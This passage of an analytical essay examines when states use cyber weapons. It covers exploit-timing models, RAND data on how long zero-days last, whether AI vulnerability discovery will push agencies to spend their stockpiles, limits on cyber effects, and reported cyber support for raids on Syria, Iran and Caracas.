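Axelrod and Iliev's fourth case doesn't fit so easily, and it doesn't involve computers. In 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, cut off the supply, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China to prevent another cutoff. China might have kept its hold on the market for years, but could use it only once. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for something more important than the captain's release. A cyber strike that reveals a flaw in an air defence system is similar, because the victim will fix the flaw if there is time.

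### What the model leaves out

The model has a single player, who decides when to strike. The victim's response appears only as a lower chance that the resource will work again. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge this and say that a model in which two sides can attack each other would be richer.

The model also assumes that the attacker knows the odds of every level of stakes, which no government does, and that each year's stakes are independent of the last. Treating the stakes as independent may be reasonable in a long peace, but not in a crisis, when tomorrow's stakes depend heavily on today's. If troops are massing on a border, an attacker might wait a week rather than a year to use an exploit.

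Finally, the model assumes that every use brings a positive gain. It has no separate term for the harms of starting a war, including retaliation. An analyst could subtract these from G(T), but the worked example doesn't, so its threshold of 2 does not justify attacking a nuclear power over a minor dispute.

Paulson and Griffin object to several of these features in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They find the stakes too vaguely defined to be useful, and note that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political climate. They also want to account explicitly for the losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned that the United States had allegedly tapped Angela Merkel's phone.

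Their version asks for the best date, τ, on which to use the weapon:

V(τ) = (wP)^τ · G(τ) + Σ over t>τ of w^t · { E[G(t)] · S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] · (1 − S^(t−τ)) }

The first term is the gain on the day of use, reduced by the delay and by the risk that the weapon no longer works. In each later period the attacker keeps gaining if the weapon is still hidden, and suffers a loss L (a negative number) if it isn't.

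Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should either strike immediately or never, because nothing improves with time. In Axelrod and Iliev's original model, the attacker waits only because the stakes might be higher next year, and should always use a resource if it lasts long enough. Paulson and Griffin's new result is that some weapons aren't worth using at all once discovery carries a penalty.

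Paulson and Griffin then let the gains drift up or down at random and simulate this 10,000 times. With a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.2, small random changes usually make the last available date the best one, and large changes favour a date near the start. When they rework Stuxnet with low Persistence and high Stealth, immediate use is always best if the gains change little, but only about 35 percent of the time if they change a lot. Paulson and Griffin pick the best date in each simulation by looking back over the whole path, which a real decision-maker can't do, so the results are a poor guide to what a president should do on the day.

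### How long exploits last

Much of the writing on cyber weapons assumes that they decay quickly. The best public data on this come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A private group of exploit developers, which RAND calls BUSBY, provided the data.

The exploits lasted much longer than is usually assumed. On average, 6.9 years passed between the discovery of a flaw and when it became public, and the median was about five years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw or software that clearly predicted a long life.

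If the risk is the same every year, a median of five years corresponds to a Persistence of about 0.87, close to the patient case in the worked example. Outsiders rediscovered and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the stockpile in a typical year, but 40 percent over the whole 14 years. Axelrod and Iliev had cited an even lower rate for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, where researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of flaws over three years.

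Developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code for reasons other than fixing the flaw. In the dataset, however, security patches ended 69 exploits and code rewrites ended 21. Those 21 could still work against anyone running the old version. Another 13 flaws were in products whose makers had stopped issuing updates, and might last as long as anyone uses the product. Since armed forces keep equipment for decades, some flaws in their systems probably last longer than the RAND average.

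None of the developers believed that a customer's use of an exploit had ever led to its discovery. If they were right, the exploits also had high Stealth, but developers don't usually learn how customers use their exploits.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small, may not be typical, and measures how often flaws become public. A rival agency that finds the same flaw will keep quiet about it, so the figures would not include its discovery.

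Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders did worse. There were only nine, but those that died had lasted less than a year and a half on average, possibly because a seller may have other customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* argues that a buyer who doesn't know who else owns an exploit has an incentive to use it before someone else exposes it.

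An attack that needs several exploits is more likely to stop working than any one of them. If four zero-days each have a Persistence of 0.87 and fail independently, the chance that all four still work after a year is about 57 percent. Axelrod and Iliev were therefore probably right that Stuxnet was more perishable than a single exploit, but on these figures its makers could have waited a year and still had a better than even chance that it would work.

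### Access and payloads decay too

An exploit is only one part of a prepared attack. In *A Matter of Time*, the main academic work on why cyber weapons don't last, political scientist Max Smeets argues that a weapon's useful life depends on the vulnerability, the access and the payload, and also on who the attacker and defender are.

An intruder's access can last longer or shorter than the exploit used to gain it. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password no longer needs the exploit, which helps explain how Volt Typhoon could stay in some networks for years. But new passwords or a rearranged network can shut an intruder out while the exploit still works.

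A payload depends on the equipment it targets. If the enemy replaces a radar's processor or sends its data by a different route, code written for the old arrangement may do nothing, even if the intruder still has access. This kind of decay is the hardest to notice from outside because the access appears intact, and only a test would show that the attack has stopped working.

Nobody has published survival figures for access or payloads comparable to RAND's for exploits, though access and payloads may matter more in a strike on command and control. The attacker needs the exploit, the access and the payload to work on the same day, so the Persistence of the whole attack is lower than that of its weakest part unless the parts tend to fail together.

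The problem grows with the size of the attack. If a plan to paralyse an air defence depended on ten separate resources, each with a Persistence of 0.87, the chance that all ten would survive a year would be about 25 percent. A planner would add spares and keep repairing whatever broke. A supporting attack on one radar would need far fewer spares and repairs.

Smeets argues in his 2018 article that a capability against military targets may be cheaper to build than one against a power grid, but a state needs many of them and has to keep them all working, because it can't know which of the enemy's forces will move first. An attack on the power grid would be available wherever the fighting began. He thinks the short life of cyber weapons benefits great powers, presumably because they can afford the upkeep. He also suggests it may explain why states have used these weapons so much less than spying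 tools.

### Will AI make agencies spend their stockpiles?

In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It planned to work with 40 partner organisations to find and patch more. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online forum post whose author disclaims any real background in cybersecurity, raises the possibility that people who hold secret exploits will respond by doing as much with them as they can now. If they expect AI to find their zero-days soon, they have only a short time left to use them.

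Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that a growing market for zero-days would have this effect. With more people looking for flaws, rediscovery would become more common and Persistence would fall, so owners would use their exploits sooner and in less important situations. AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

Well-known experts also expect stockpiles of exploits to shrink. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that software companies could use AI to remove flaws faster than governments can exploit them, as *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports. Green was concerned with government hacking in general, including the hacking of criminal suspects' phones. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws means the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for its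 own operations.

The forum post lists several reasons why the argument might be wrong, and the model helps to show how much each one matters.

AI may not find the same flaws that agencies hold. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between agencies' flaws and publicly discovered ones had been low partly because exploit developers and public bug hunters looked for different things with different methods. Automated testing, for example, tends to find different flaws than a person reading the code does. That difference may be shrinking, since AI systems can read code too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found. AI-discovered flaws were more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*.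 Agencies prize such flaws.

Still, the overlap would have to be large to change an agency's behaviour. Starting from RAND's figure of 0.87, defenders using AI would have to eliminate about another third of a stockpile every year to bring the best threshold down from 16 to 4, and about 60 percent to bring it down to 2. Owners also have to install the fix before a flaw is eliminated, and only 15 percent of the industrial operators in a survey cited by IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* patched at least monthly. Outsiders can't measure the overlap because stockpiles are secret.

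Another reason for doubt is that an exploit may be worth so much more in a crisis that waiting makes sense even if the exploit will probably be lost. Raising the top face of the die from 32 to 320, with Persistence still at 0.3, moves the best threshold back up to 16. This is probably the strongest counterargument in the case of a first strike on command and control, since blinding an enemy on the first day of a major war is worth far more than anything the same access could do in an ordinary year. It is much weaker for an exploit that opens ordinary phones, which is about as useful this year as next.

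The post also suggests that agencies expecting good AI tools of their own will feel less urgency, because they can replace the exploits they lose. Replacement does seem to be getting easier. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) described zero-day exploitation as increasingly difficult and expensive, and in RAND's data the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports a test in which Mythos started from 21 flaws in the core of an operating system and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. The flaws already had published patches, so the test shows how fast AI can write an exploit but not how fast it finds a new flaw.

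But agencies that can easily replace exploits will use them more freely. They don't need to hurry to use an exploit before losing it, and the main reason for saving it is gone too. Suppose an attacker with a Persistence of 0.9 has an 80 percent chance of replacing any lost resource within the year, at no cost. The best threshold for using the resource drops from 16 to 8. This applies only to the exploits themselves, however, since AI can't quickly rebuild five years of access to an isolated military network.

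AI may also reduce Stealth, which has the opposite effect and raises the threshold for using an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of it, before the patch was public. If a rumour is enough, an agency that uses an exploit even once may reveal it to everyone. In the worked example, cutting Stealth to zero at a Persistence of 0.3 raises the best threshold from 2 to 4, a small change compared with the effect of falling Persistence.

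The timing is also doubtful. According to the post, agencies could have anticipated this from months of rapid improvement in AI models, so any rush may have started before the announcement.

An agency with an expiring zero-day can also use it to break in, steal passwords and then stay quiet. The exploit may stop working a month later, but the access could last for years. If AI shortens the lives of exploits, the first result may well be a wave of this kind of prepositioning.

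## Turning an intrusion into a military effect

Once the attacker has access, the payload can stop a system, slow it down, or falsify or erase its data. How much this helps the attacker depends on how long the effect lasts and what the enemy's operators do in the meantime.

### Stopping, slowing, falsifying and erasing

Stopping a system is the simplest effect to achieve. A payload might shut down the program that sends radar tracks to a command post, or make a router drop its traffic. Operators will probably notice within minutes, and the outage lasts until somebody restarts the machine or sends the data another way. To keep the system down for longer, the attacker has to stop it again each time it comes back, while technicians look for the cause.

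A slowdown is easier to overlook, because military networks are often slow anyway. Half a minute of delay could ruin a missile engagement but would hardly affect a supply request, so an attacker needs much longer delays to hurt logistics. But supply systems may be easier to reach. More than 90 percent of the US military's deployment and distribution transactions go through unclassified systems, according to a figure quoted in *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) by Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who helped set up the first joint American cyber command in 1998.

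Falsified data mislead operators until someone notices that two sources disagree, which might take minutes in an air battle and weeks in an inventory system. The damage continues after that, because operators have to work out what else is wrong. When a few centrifuges failed at Natanz, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 machines to look for sabotage.

Healey also quotes a scenario by the cyber scholar Daniel Moore in which Americans discover Chinese hackers in the network that lets operators take control of Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The Americans would have to take the network down to investigate, since a misdirected missile might hit their own side, and they might not trust it again for the rest of the war. But Healey found no clear case of hackers attacking trust in a military system during a battle. The closest case was in 2022, when a pro-Russian hacker posted screenshots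 from Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. He seems to have exaggerated his access, possibly in a failed attempt to make Ukrainian commanders stop using Delta.

Erasing data or software usually has the longest effect. Technicians have to reinstall each machine from a clean copy, and anything without a backup is lost. If the payload destroys the code a device needs to start, they may have to replace the device. Still, a radar crew with a spare disk and some practice might be working again in hours. A depot that lost its stock records could take much longer, because soldiers would have to count the shells by hand.

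### How operators carry on without the network

A unit that loses its data link can keep fighting by voice radio while the link is down. A radar operator can read out an aircraft's position, height and heading, and a battery commander can plot them on a map. This is slow and handles far fewer aircraft than a data link. An attacker can also jam the radio or listen in, and so might want to force a unit to use it.

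Landlines are harder to jam and, if they run separately from the computer network, hard to hack. But they tie a headquarters to one place, and shellfire cuts them. Many modern telephones also send calls over the computer network, so they may fail along with it. Couriers avoid both hacking and jamming and are fast enough to bring a brigade its orders for the next day, but they are too slow to help against a bomber ten minutes away.

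Standing orders set out what a unit should do when it loses contact with its commanders. For example, they might let an air-defence battery fire at any aircraft it can't identify, which keeps the defence working but endangers friendly aircraft. If they require the battery to hold fire instead, cutting the link is enough to let attacking bombers through.

Supply staff can probably work by telephone and paper for days, though more slowly. Air defence crews have the least time to switch, so they most need to have practised doing it. Ukrainian forces switched to other means of communication after Russia's 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network. Healey warns that such workarounds are getting scarcer as armed forces rely more on computers, since there are "only so many fax machines, sextants, or printed maps to go around".

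### The subversive trilemma

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) offers the best-known recent explanation for why cyber attacks haven't had larger effects. Maschmeyer argues that hacking is a form of subversion, like planting a spy in an institution. The attacker secretly exploits a system that someone else designed, and usually fails if the victim finds out in time.

Attackers turning an intrusion into a military effect must trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing its effect. Intensity combines how much the operation damages each target with how many targets it hits. Control is the attacker's ability to direct both the target system and the effects that follow. A team that hurries has less time to study the target, so it makes mistakes and loses control. A team that wants more intense effects needs wider or deeper access,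 which takes longer and raises the risk of discovery. Careful control also takes time and usually means hitting fewer targets. Stuxnet, which had intense and carefully calibrated effects, took five years to develop.

Maschmeyer tests the idea on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all of them attributed to Russian state-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
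|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disabled computers days before a presidential election | Backups, within 20 hours |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Manual control, within 6 hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Cut about 200 megawatts of power | Manual control, within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Data permanently lost |
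| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted files at about 200 targets | Reversible |

The defenders recovered quickly from the first three attacks. In 2015 the hackers tried to prolong the blackout by erasing the power companies' computers and flooding their support lines with calls, but staff at the Soviet-era plants switched to manual control. The lost power equaled about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily energy consumption. The 2016 malware was more advanced and could in theory have damaged equipment, but the hackers hadn't noticed that the control systems reversed network addresses, so some of their commands were meaningless.

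NotPetya did far more harm. The hackers hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself to 65 countries. It cut Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5 percent. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and led to American sanctions. Maschmeyer therefore considers its scale partly an accident and evidence that the hackers lost control. With BadRabbit, the same group limited the spread and made the encryption reversible, and the operation achieved very little.

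The recovery times are good evidence that defenders can undo cyber effects quickly, but the evidence for the trade-off is weaker. There are only five cases, and the preparation times depend on when the count starts. The 31 months for the Kyiv attack, for example, include the 19 months spent on the previous one. BadRabbit's development seems to have begun before NotPetya's, and the two shared most of their code, so it is hard to attribute BadRabbit's longer preparation to greater care. About 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is also odd for an operation supposedly under good control.

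The bigger limitation of these cases as evidence about first strikes is that the targets were civilian, and Maschmeyer found no sign that the hackers had coordinated any of the attacks with military action. The cases don't show what would have happened if bombers had arrived during the six hours without power.

### Objections to the trilemma

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs between speed, scale and control are real but doubts that they are special to hacking, since American bomber commanders in the Second World War faced them too. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, points out that a bomb has the same explosive power whether or not the victim knows it is coming. A cyber payload works only if the target system behaves as the attacker expects, and a victim who discovers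 the payload can remove it. This is a disadvantage for a planner who has to promise a result at a particular hour.

Healey's more damaging objection is that a single operation can sometimes reach thousands of victims through a product they all use. Russia's SolarWinds espionage campaign, for instance, gave it access to 18,000 organisations, and it exploited more than a hundred of them. Maschmeyer answers that larger attacks are harder to control and contribute less clearly to any particular goal. That is persuasive for peacetime sabotage, when the attacker wants to avoid a scandal, but a state about to start a war may care much less about collateral damage as long as its own forces keep working. Maschmeyer himself had written in 2021 that a state facing losses in a high-stakes rivalry might accept less control.

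Healey also notes that researchers took their evidence from years when states were fairly restrained, and usually judged attacks one at a time, which misses the cumulative effect of a campaign. Maschmeyer replies that wanting a more intense effect doesn't make it easier to achieve. The two also disagree about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, but both wrote before the current models existed.

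Healey made a point similar to the trilemma in 2013, when he wrote that cyber attacks had been widespread or lasting, but never both. Paralysing a force for days would require both. NotPetya arguably came closest, but its makers could not control where it spread.

### Twenty nodes at once

Suppose an air defence depends on 20 nodes (command posts and data hubs), and the attacker needs all of them to fail at the same time. If each attack has a 95 percent chance of working and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 attacks work is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the overall chance is 82 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, the attacker would need about 99.7 percent at each node. Even distinguishing a 95 percent attack from a 99 percent one would take roughly a hundred realistic trials, and an attacker may not be able to run any.

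But these assumptions are too strict in some ways and too generous in others.

| What the attacker needs | 95% at each node | 99% at each node |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 independent nodes fail | 36% | 82% |
| At least 18 of the 20 fail | 92% | 99.9% |
| All 20 fail through one shared flaw | 95% | 99% |
| All 20 fail, and so do 20 independent backups | 13% | 67% |

Partial disruption may be enough, which would greatly improve the attacker's odds. With an 80 percent chance of disrupting each node, the attacker would disrupt all 20 about 1 percent of the time but at least 15 about 80 percent of the time. The attacker can't choose which nodes survive, though, and one of them may be on the bombers' route.

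Nodes that run the same software may also fail together. In the late 1990s, a software error left the American cruiser USS Yorktown dead in the water, and Healey warns that an attack on a shared flaw might disable every ship that has it at once. In the extreme case, the exploit works on every node or on none, so a 95 percent chance at each node is also a 95 percent chance overall. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the exploit has a 96 percent chance of working at all and then a 99 percent chance at each node, so the overall chance is about 79 percent.

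Shared software also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because one patch can protect every node. If the nodes are independent and each attack has a 95 percent chance of working, an attacker who needs only 15 of the 20 nodes to fail is nearly certain to succeed. If all the attacks depend on one flaw, there is a 5 percent chance that every attack fails. A shared flaw is therefore most useful to an attacker who needs every node to fail, as in a disarming strike.

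Backups make the attacker's job harder. If each of the 20 nodes has an independent backup, the attacker has to disable 40 targets, and with a 95 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling them all falls to 13 percent. If one of the backups is a landline or a courier, the payload can't disable it, so the chance that every path fails is zero. The same is true if the attacker doesn't know about one of the paths.

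The nodes also have to stay down together. Suppose all 20 attacks work, outages last six hours on average, and each node is equally likely to come back at any moment. After one hour, there is only about a 4 percent chance that all 20 are still down, but about a 93 percent chance that at least 15 are. A short, partial outage in an air defence is therefore a much more reasonable goal than a total shutdown.

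### Knowing whether the target is down

A drone or satellite can photograph the crater after an air raid, but a radar with crashed software looks the same from above as a working one. If the radar stops transmitting, the payload may have worked, or the crew may have switched the radar off to hide from missiles that home in on its signal.

Acton (2017) explains in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* why damage assessment is likely to be harder after a precise cyber attack than after a bombing. Many cyber effects are temporary, so the attacker has to keep watching the target instead of checking it once. If the payload is meant to prevent a missile launch, the attacker may not learn whether it works until the enemy tries to launch. If the target network is isolated, a report on the attack's effects may have to leave on a memory stick, which is probably too slow to be useful in a battle.

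The defender can also interfere. Once operators know about the attack, they may close the connection the attacker is using to watch them, or leave it open and send false reports of failure. According to the publisher's summary of Lindsay's *Age of Deception* (2025), the digital complexity that gives hackers more chances to deceive also lets defenders deceive them.

Cyber attackers have some advantages in checking whether an attack worked. Acton notes that a payload can send back data on its own effects, which a bomb can't easily do. An attacker may also be able to monitor a radar's emissions from outside, and Acton presumes that Israel had some way of checking before it sent aircraft into Syria in 2007.

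A commander who wrongly believes that a missile battery is down may lose aircrews, while one who cannot confirm that a battery is down may waste weapons on it or miss the chance to attack. Suppose the commander is 95 percent sure that the battery is down, and that a working battery would destroy two aircraft. The expected loss is a tenth of an aircraft, or five missiles if an aircraft costs as much as 50, even before counting the crews. Firing one missile at the battery first therefore makes sense if the missile is likely to destroy it.

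The cyber attack may still be useful, since a blinded battery is less likely to shoot down the missile or move out of the way. But a commander who sends a missile to every target saves few missiles by hacking the targets. The bombing can also disrupt the hacking, because the hackers' code travels over physical cables and through server farms. An article in War on the Rocks warns that cyber and kinetic attacks may interfere with each other without careful planning. A bomb that cuts the wrong cable could end the intrusion and leave the attacker unable to see its effects.

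### Why force has to follow

In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) makes the classic case against expecting too much from cyber attacks. He argues that people who warn of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" describe what hackers could damage without explaining what an attacker would gain. Most of the damage is temporary, he argues, and an attack on communications is a "soft kill" that matters only if the attacker then uses military force or otherwise weakens the enemy permanently. He compares such an attack to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but still needed infantry to break through.

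Gartzke also calls cyber advantages "use and lose" capabilities. An attacker with no forces ready to exploit the confusion gives away a secret and angers an enemy for little gain. Gartzke concludes that cyberwar will mostly benefit states that are already strong. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion from the attack on Natanz. It argues that cyber capabilities can marginally increase the power of stronger states over weaker ones, but that turning them into weapons is more complex than people assume. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes cyber operations as typically a complement to other kinds of power, but makes an exception for nuclear crises, where combining them could be very dangerous.

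Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion*, report a statistical analysis of military campaigns around the world over 11 years. Countries rarely used cyber operations to support or replace conventional ones, partly because the two are hard to coordinate and partly because they serve different political purposes. Secret cyber support for a raid might never appear in such data, however, so this support is probably somewhat more common than the analysis suggests.

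A few hours of confusion may be all the attacker needs. Gartzke largely accepts this, writing that an opponent who "cannot shoot, move, resupply, or communicate will be easier to defeat". His argument is strongest against the idea of winning a war by hacking alone. A first strike with aircraft and missiles already on their way meets his condition, and the remaining question is how much military advantage a few hours would give.

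Cyber operations could be very valuable in a naval battle. Healey describes a 2022 paper by J. D. Work that modelled battles between American and Chinese fleets. Large exchanges of missiles magnified small advantages, and the side that used cyber operations to support its missiles damaged or sank more enemy ships. A model like this can estimate the value of a successful cyber attack, but not how likely one is to succeed. Healey also thinks that even fairly unsophisticated operations might delay American forces long enough for China to achieve limited objectives in Taiwan.

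Acton is more cautious about wars between major powers. He expects that Russian or Chinese forces would probably remain formidable even after an attacker had compromised their networks, and that American networks would probably be compromised too. Both sides would then fight with damaged communications, and the side that had practised operating without communications might do better. In a war lasting months, a few hours of confusion at the start would matter much less, unless the attacker used them to destroy or capture something the defender couldn't get back.

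## Cyber attacks that opened a single raid or air strike

Supporting a single raid is probably the easiest military use of a cyber attack, because the enemy's radars or communications need to fail in only one area for an hour or two, and the attacker has aircraft ready to use the gap. Officials and journalists have credited cyber attacks with helping three such raids: Israel's bombing of a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

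All three raids succeeded. It is much harder to tell whether a network intrusion made the defences fail, because in every case they had also been jammed or bombed.

### Syria, 2007

On the night of 5 September 2007, four Israeli F-15s and four F-16s set out to destroy al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was secretly building near the Euphrates with North Korean help. They dropped about 17 tons of explosives and returned without loss. None of the eight was a stealth aircraft, and Syria had spent decades building its air defences. Yet Syria did not launch a single air-defence missile, according to Israeli officials cited in *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials.

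Most of the case for a cyber attack comes from the trade magazine Aviation Week. American intelligence was monitoring Syria's electronic emissions during the raid, and *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007) reports what analysts saw. The Israelis first attacked a single radar site near the Turkish border with what looked like a mix of electronic attack and precision bombs. Almost immediately, the entire Syrian radar system went off the air and stayed off until the raid ended. The analysts also believed the Israelis had got into the air defence network, partly by beaming signals from aircraft and partly through links between computers.

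In a more dramatic version of the story, Israel used something similar to Suter, a system that BAE Systems developed for the US Air Force. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) attributed this suggestion to American industry sources and retired officers. A Suter operator locates an enemy antenna precisely and sends data into it. The operator can then reportedly see what the enemy's sensors see, insert false targets, or take over as the system's administrator and point the sensors away from approaching aircraft. Such an attack arrives by radio, like jamming, but counts as a cyber attack in the strict sense because it breaks into computers.

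But these sources were describing what Suter could do and didn't know which techniques Israel had used, as ABC News acknowledged. Later accounts have repeated the details with more certainty. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a summary on the website of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes fabricated messages and phantom targets, but takes them from a trade-press article from March 2008. Israel admitted to the strike in March 2018 and released videos of it, but kept much of the mission secret. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* still described the use of Suter only as "widely believed".

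Makovsky gives a much simpler explanation, that the Israelis blinded the air defences with "standard electronic scrambling tools" (jamming) and flew along the Syrian-Turkish border to avoid radar. The route is also uncertain, since The War Zone reports that the aircraft crossed Lebanon and almost the whole length of Syria. Syria's air defences were vulnerable because they were centralised and relied on dedicated radio links. A retired senior officer also told Fulghum and colleagues that Syria had kept the reactor so secret that it hadn't assigned enough air defences to protect it.

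The two popular accounts of the cyber attack are hard to reconcile, because operators whose radar system had gone off the air would not have been looking at a convincing picture of an empty sky. Both things could have happened at different sites, but the American monitoring supports only the claim that radars went silent, and it can't show why. Some crews may have switched off their radars after learning that bombs had hit another site. The raid itself is well documented, but the evidence for the jamming and the radar silence comes from officials and analysts who mostly spoke anonymously, and the claim that operators saw a false picture is close to rumour.

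There is better evidence that Israel used hacking, or at least the theft of computer files, to find the target. In March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied about three dozen photographs of the reactor from a computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who was visiting Vienna. Makovsky says they broke into his house there while he was out, but CCDCOE cites a report that they installed a hidden program on his laptop. The photographs persuaded Israel that the building was a reactor.

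Whatever silenced the radars allowed Israel to keep the attack small. This also helped politically, because Israeli officials thought President Bashar al-Assad was less likely to retaliate if he could deny that anything important had happened. A large bombing campaign against his air defences would have made denial very difficult. But he could still have retaliated. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, later said that Syria could have launched 100 missiles the following morning. Even if the strongest claims about the cyber attack are true, it supported the air strike but did nothing to disarm Syria.

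### Iran, June 2025

In Operation Midnight Hammer, American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in less than half an hour. Unnamed officials told The Record that Cyber Command had attacked an aim point, and that this helped prevent Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the aircraft. The NSA supplied the intelligence.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already said publicly that Cyber Command supported the strike, and the command later said it was proud of its support. Neither explained what the hackers did. The Record also withheld some details at its sources' request.

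This account is more specific than any about Syria because it identifies both an intrusion and a result, but all of it comes from the attacker's side. The officials did not say how many Iranian batteries could otherwise have fired, so outsiders cannot estimate how much the cyber attack helped.

The number may have been small, because Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week. On 14 June, the Israeli military spokesman Effie Defrin said that more than 70 fighter jets had attacked overnight, spending about two and a half hours over Tehran and striking over 40 targets, including missile sites and advanced air defence systems. "The road to Tehran is open," he said, in a briefing quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Military spokesmen exaggerate in wartime, but an air force would be unlikely to keep fighters over a capital for that long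 if the defences around it were working properly.

Defrin's statement does not show that every battery near the nuclear sites was gone. Some may have survived but failed to fire for other reasons. The bombers that attacked Fordo were B-2s, which are designed to be hard to see on radar, so even a fully working battery might never have detected them.

The cyber attack could still have been worth the effort to reduce the risk of losing a bomber. If three working batteries remained near the bombers' route and each had a 2 percent chance of shooting one down, the chance of losing at least one bomber would be about 6 percent. A cyber attack with an 80 percent chance of stopping each battery would reduce that to about 1 percent. The United States has only about 20 B-2s, so a planner would welcome that improvement. But in this example the raid would very probably have succeeded without the cyber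 attack, and the real figures could be lower or higher.

### Caracas, January 2026

In Operation Absolute Resolve, American special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter and seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, with about 150 aircraft in the air. President Donald Trump said afterwards the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Caine said Cyber Command, Space Command and others had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the helicopters.

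Unnamed officials told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power in Caracas, restored it within minutes, and interfered with air defence radar, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Officials cited by The Record also claimed that cyber operations had disrupted handheld radios.

Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) went further still, attributing the blackout to an invisible manipulation of the grid's control systems rather than to bombed towers or cut power lines. This is at best incomplete, because American forces had apparently shot up parts of the grid.

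Videos and photographs that began to appear on 5 January show damage at several substations, according to CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*. At two of them, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, the images show apparent bullet holes, wrecked equipment, blown doors and leaking oil. Later videos show fires still burning at a third substation, inside the Fuerte Tiuna military complex. The monitoring group Airwars confirmed the locations and said the attackers had used heavy weapons and explosives. Venezuelan officials said the damage had put several transmission lines out of service.

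Grid and military experts who saw the images told CyberScoop that this damage could explain the outages without any cyber attack. Patrick Miller, who runs a company that secures industrial systems, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyber attack. The Pentagon and Cyber Command had not publicly confirmed that hackers caused the blackout.

### How long the lights were out

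The length of the outage should help show whether hacking or physical damage caused it, since a hacked grid can come back as soon as operators regain control, while a wrecked transformer must be repaired or bypassed. But the reports conflict. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* reports that power returned within two hours at some sites. Officials cited by The New York Times gave a much longer recovery time near the base where American forces captured Maduro, and SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* gives an even longer one.

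| Account | Area | Time without power |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, via SecurityWeek | Most residents affected | A few minutes |
| Officials, via SecurityWeek | Some neighbourhoods near the base | Up to 36 hours |
| SC Media | Neighbourhoods near the base | Up to three days |
| Axios | Several affected substations | Less than two hours |
| Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, in CyberScoop | The areas that lost power | A couple of hours |

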